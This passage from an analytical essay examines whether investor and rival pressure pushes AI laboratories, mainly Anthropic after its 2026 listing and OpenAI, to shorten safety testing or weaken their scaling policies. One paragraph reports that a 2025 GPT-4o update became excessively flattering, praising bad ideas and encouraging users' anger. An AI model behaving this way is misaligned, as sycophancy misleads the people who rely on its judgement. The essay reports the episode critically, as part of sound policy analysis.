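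On 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus again, to say that it had met a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on the safeguards it needs as its models improve. The threshold is for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic based this judgement on the models it expected to build, not those it already had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a safety report from the day before found that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the report covers a single model and the amendment the company's overall progress.

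On 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Future of Life Institute published a public statement, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Anthropic said in its amended prospectus that humans would stay involved in developing its models, and that it was considering changing its policy to guarantee this.

Anthropic has supported slowing down, but only if other laboratories do too. In June 2026 it called on all laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began to build their successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). According to Mowshowitz, it told investors in October that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would adopt other measures for pacing development only if the whole industry did. Gan's model would predict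 this position.

The prospectus covers harm to outsiders mainly where it might also hurt shareholders. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects to this and argues that AI companies should publish a second prospectus for everyone else. Anthropic did disclose one risk that bears on outsiders, which is that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, an accident could do $1 trillion of damage and bankrupt the company, and the victims would still go mostly uncompensated.

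In a letter to investors, Anthropic's founders called the company "deeply values-driven" and said they had founded it largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Mowshowitz thinks the rest of the document plays this down, and that Anthropic understated both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to look like a normal company. If he is right, investors affected what Anthropic said about safety before they owned any listed shares, but that wouldn't show that they affected what it did.

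### Can Anthropic afford to wait?

Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site. Computing costs fell from 160 per cent of revenue in 2025 to 48 per cent in the first half of 2026. Anthropic also reported a net loss of about $81 billion for that half-year, but about $72 billion of it came from revaluing notes that convert into shares, a liability that grew on paper as the company's value rose.

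The commitments are much larger than the revenue. 虎嗅网 puts future spending on computing services and leases at more than $530 billion over eight to ten years, including about $115 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $45 billion with Microsoft. Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion in total.

Even the higher figure wouldn't force Anthropic to rush a model out soon. Spread evenly over ten years, $800 billion is $80 billion a year. Anthropic had about $131 billion before the listing and netted about $117 billion from selling shares, which together would cover three years of those payments with no revenue. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of $67 billion. The payments probably rise over time, and Anthropic also has salaries and other costs, so the pressure could be far greater by 2029.

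The share price could matter sooner. Suppose that postponing a new model by a month cost Anthropic a tenth of that month's revenue, or about $560 million. If investors took the delay as a bad sign and lowered the company's valuation by 1 per cent, shareholders would lose $15 billion, about 27 times as much. Managers who watched the share price, or who paid their researchers in shares, might therefore reject a delay that they could easily accept if they thought only about cash.

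Some of Anthropic's shareholders also profit from its spending. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom bought about $1 billion of shares in the listing. Broadcom also supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to lend it money to pay for that equipment. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, and in return the further financing that Anthropic could request from it fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. Like the chip maker in the earlier example, these suppliers may profit from a race even if it lowers the value of their Anthropic shares.

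### Votes, trustees and the law

Public shareholders can't dismiss Anthropic's managers. Seven founders, including Dario Amodei, belong to a company that holds a single special share carrying 50.1 per cent of the votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Lichtenberg (2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*) counts five classes of shares, one of which the public could buy.

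The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the company's board, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). In principle, the trustees could choose directors who would remove a reckless chief executive. But Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together, and that the trust gains full control only after enough founders have left. He also regards it as a body for good corporate governance, without particular expertise in AI safety.

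Before Anthropic's listing, two people familiar with the plans told The Information that the founders' supervoting power would help protect them from outside shareholders (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). The company's leaders must therefore have thought that pressure from shareholders was possible, but it is unclear whether they expected demands for speed, cost cuts or something else.

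Anthropic is a public benefit corporation incorporated in Delaware, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, a shareholder who complains that extra testing has reduced profits will usually lose if the directors made an informed decision without a conflict of interest. The same rule protects directors who balance the interests in favour of speed. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, so a member of the public who fears a dangerous model can't. In a listed company, shareholders who sue need 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million worth is about 24,000 shares.

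Legal scholars doubt that such arrangements can do much more. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) discussed the filing with Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law scholar who had argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2023 that even creative governance structures would struggle to restrain the profit motive. Tallarita was writing just after OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days with a mostly new board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but the company couldn't have survived losing its staff and funders. Anthropic's founders could probably resist investors better than that board did, because they lead the staff.

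### The listing, and OpenAI's decision to wait

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each on 18 November, and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic had sold 1.10 billion shares and earlier shareholders had sold another 24 million, for a total of $93.5 billion. A private sale at the same price raised another $26 billion. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November.

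At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that some people had expected $2 trillion, and that OpenAI had lowered the valuation it was seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion. The gap between Anthropic's valuation and the one OpenAI was seeking might seem surprisingly small if investors expected one winner.

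These values fit either the belief that one company will take the whole market or the belief that the two will share it. An investor who expected the winner to be worth $2.75 trillion and the loser nothing, and who gave Anthropic a 55 per cent chance of winning, would value Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion and OpenAI at about $1.25 trillion. An investor who was certain that the two would share the market in those proportions for decades would pay the same prices.

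When Anthropic first filed papers with the regulator in June, analysts argued that going public first could be decisive, because investors might not want to fund two such large share sales at once (Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, 2026). If they were right, the two laboratories had a reason to hurry for investors' money as well as for customers. Anthropic also released its strongest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, nine days before it set the share price. No published record connects the two dates, and the company had already been releasing models every few months.

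OpenAI's decision in September counts against the idea that laboratories had to list as soon as they could. Parekh (2026) wrote in the newsletter *AI* that observers now expected the company to list in 2027. Altman had never seemed keen to go public. He told the *Big Technology* podcast in December 2025 that he was "0%" excited about running a public company, although he accepted that OpenAI might one day need public shareholders.

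Staying private didn't free OpenAI from investors' conditions:

| Funding | Condition |
|---|---|
| October 2024: $6.6 billion | Investors could reclaim their money if OpenAI didn't change its corporate structure within two years |
| March 2025: up to $40 billion, led by SoftBank | The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025 |
| February 2026: up to $50 billion from Amazon | Amazon would pay $35 billion of it only after OpenAI met certain conditions, which The Information reported could include a listing or achieving AGI |

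SoftBank's March 2025 condition that OpenAI restructure by the end of the year is the clearest documented case of investors putting pressure on an AI laboratory. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, two months early. It would probably have restructured eventually without the deadline, since Altman had his own reasons for wanting ordinary shares. The condition concerned who owned OpenAI and how much they could earn. The amount SoftBank owed didn't depend on when OpenAI released a model or how long it spent on testing.

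A payment for reaching AGI would be different, because a laboratory could earn it sooner by moving researchers from safety to capabilities. If the final contract includes such a payment, it resembles SoftBank's payment to Cruise for driverless service, which also rewarded an achievement without requiring evidence that it was safe. If a stock market listing would also release the money, OpenAI may have delayed a $35 billion payment by waiting to list, much as Cruise delayed its payment from SoftBank.

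SpaceX, the third listed competitor, also earns money from the growth of its rival Anthropic. According to SpaceX's prospectus, as summarised by the investment firm InterCapital, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $45 billion for computing power through May 2029, or about $1.25 billion a month over three years. The computers are in the Colossus data centres, which xAI built to train its own models. A company that was sure the leading laboratory would take the whole market would be unlikely to rent it computing power. SpaceX may have had capacity that it couldn't use, or may have decided that an assured income was worth more than a small chance of first place.

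### Shorter tests at OpenAI

The best-known reports of hurried testing concern OpenAI. In May 2024 it released GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, one day before Google's annual developer conference. *The Washington Post* reported that July that the team checking the model for catastrophic risks had only about a week, and that managers had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," one employee said. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's event, which makes competition with Google the documented reason for the date.

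In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, after speaking to eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that staff and outside testers now had days to examine new models. Some had less than a week for o3, a reasoning model. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure for the shorter testing. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

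This is close to the comparison that the definition of cutting a safety corner requires, because OpenAI tested for longer when it had fewer strong rivals. But it also had much less experience in 2022, and automated tests can do in an afternoon what once took a person weeks. The number of faults that testers missed would be better evidence than how long they tested.

One such fault had no obvious link to a deadline. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and found that the model had become far too flattering, praising bad ideas and encouraging people's anger. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI explained that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour "slightly off", but that it had launched the update because users in trials liked it. It called this the wrong decision. OpenAI did not mention investors or a rival's release in that explanation. Managers gave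 more weight to users' approval than to testers' unease, which could have happened in a company with no competitors.

### Rules that depend on rivals

Laboratories' safety rules also take account of what rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards that dangerous models need. The new version said OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce any adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar clause since 2024. Anthropic argued that once another developer had created the danger, a second unsafe model would add little to it.

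Such a clause could make a race less likely or more likely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can hold back because each will speed up if the other does, so announcing that response in advance might deter a rival. But it won't deter a laboratory that intends to race regardless of what others do, and one careless release could then lower standards at several companies. The clauses also apply to a rival's carelessness, not its commercial success, so OpenAI couldn't use this one merely because Google had a better model.

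In February 2026 Anthropic went further by dropping its promise, made in 2023, not to train a model above certain capability levels unless it already had adequate safeguards. The third version of its policy instead listed separately what Anthropic would do alone and what it thought the whole industry should do, and provided for regular risk reports. Anthropic still promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

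Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed the change to the company's rivals. He told *TIME* that it didn't make sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that stopping wouldn't have helped anyone. He denied that Anthropic was giving in to market incentives. Investors had put $30 billion into Anthropic twelve days earlier, at a valuation of $380 billion, but there is no evidence that they asked for the change or knew of it.

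The remaining promise may seldom apply, because the lead changes so often that a company expecting to lose it in two months can reasonably say it isn't leading. In its first years, the policy required Anthropic to show that its safeguards were good enough, but now Anthropic can continue development whenever it is unclear whether it leads.

### Restraint that cost money

Other decisions went the opposite way. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it wouldn't release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access to a few dozen organisations, including large technology companies, so they could repair their systems first. It still has a similar arrangement, in which anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, but organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research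 must apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions.

Seven weeks after withholding its best model, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, more than twice its value in February. Investors evidently didn't demand that it sell everything it had built. They may have taken the decision to withhold the model as a sign of how capable it was.

Holding a model back also has commercial advantages. Rivals can't train their own models on its answers, and a laboratory short of computing power avoids a surge of new customers. Anthropic could also keep using Mythos in its own research, which by Korinek and Vipra's reasoning would help it pull further ahead. Withholding Mythos reduced the risk from hackers but may not have reduced the risk from a faster race. Anthropic gave safety as its reason, without citing investors or rivals.

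Moonshot, a private Chinese laboratory, removed material on cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, The Next Web reported in October 2026. Moonshot published the model's weights two weeks after its release, so it had more reason than most developers to remove the danger beforehand. The loss was also limited, because the new model was still far better at hacking than the previous one, which had scored 33 per cent, and few customers choose a model for that ability. No investor or rival is known to have influenced the choice.

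Anthropic lost more in its dispute with the US Department of Defense. The company refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them. The department then designated Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere, as Nolan reports. In March, Reuters reported that some investors were urging the company to calm the dispute, but Anthropic sued the government instead.

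This is the only case here in which investors reportedly pressed a laboratory directly over its safeguards. They wanted it to protect its business, as the investor claim predicts, but they didn't succeed. Anthropic didn't lose its shareholders' support either, since the $65 billion came less than three months later. But the dispute was about how a customer could use the models, and a company might refuse to compromise on that while still rushing its own tests.

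Business customers could in theory reward caution, but they reward reliability more than safety in general. Anthropic earned about 83 per cent of its 2025 revenue from usage-based charges, and more than 11,900 customers pay it over $100,000 a year. A bank that uses a model on its clients' accounts has good reason to care whether the model leaks data or invents figures, but less reason to care whether it could help someone make a weapon, because others would bear that harm.

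Customers also leave for better products. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, after much faster growth earlier in the year. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown partly on users' dislike of several of the company's models and on the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He estimates from prediction markets that the news lowered Anthropic's expected value by about 4 per cent, or some $60 billion if it was worth $1.5 trillion. A manager there would have learned from customers that falling behind is expensive, and investors' reaction then reinforced the lesson.

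### Comparing a listed Anthropic with an unlisted OpenAI

Of the two leading independent laboratories, Anthropic has had public shareholders since November 2026 and OpenAI has not. A researcher could compare how long each laboratory spent on testing before a release in the year before the listing and the year after. If Anthropic's tests became shorter and OpenAI's didn't, public shareholders might be the cause.

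A small difference would be undetectable. Suppose each company releases six major models a year, and testing times typically vary by ten days from one model to the next. Chance alone could then easily produce a two-week gap between the two companies' changes in testing time. Choosing the dates is also difficult, because Anthropic had begun to prepare for the listing by June 2026. It may have started trying to please future shareholders months before the listing, and a comparison that began in November would miss that change.

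OpenAI is also a poor example of a company without investor pressure. It raised $122 billion in its spring 2026 round, wants a valuation of $1.25 trillion and may list in 2027. Comparing it with Anthropic could show what a public listing adds to the pressure from private investors, but not the effect of that private pressure itself. The two companies are also rivals, so OpenAI might shorten its tests to keep up with Anthropic, which would hide the effect of the listing.

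The listing gave Anthropic money that could pay for more testing, but also a share price that could discourage it. The company must now disclose more, so it may appear to have more safety problems simply because outsiders hear about them. The independent audits that both companies promised in the White House Accord would help correct for this if the auditors recorded testing times and the faults that testing missed in the same way at each company.

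If Anthropic's behaviour didn't change, that might be because of its founders' voting power. The result would then be weak evidence of how a laboratory would behave if its shareholders could replace its managers.

Some patterns would be more informative than a before-and-after comparison. Anthropic now reports its financial results every quarter. If its releases began to cluster in the weeks before those reports, and the models released then had shorter safety tests, competition could hardly be the explanation, because rivals don't time their launches by Anthropic's reporting schedule. OpenAI's eventual listing would provide a second comparison. If its safety tests became shorter after that listing but not after Anthropic's, coincidence would be a less likely explanation.

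Anthropic's daily share price could also show what investors believe about the market. In the example where one of the two companies ends up with everything, news that raised OpenAI's odds by 5 percentage points would cut Anthropic's value by about $137 billion, or 9 per cent. If investors expected the two to share a growing market, the same news might barely move Anthropic's shares, and could raise them if investors took it as a sign that people would spend more on AI from every company.
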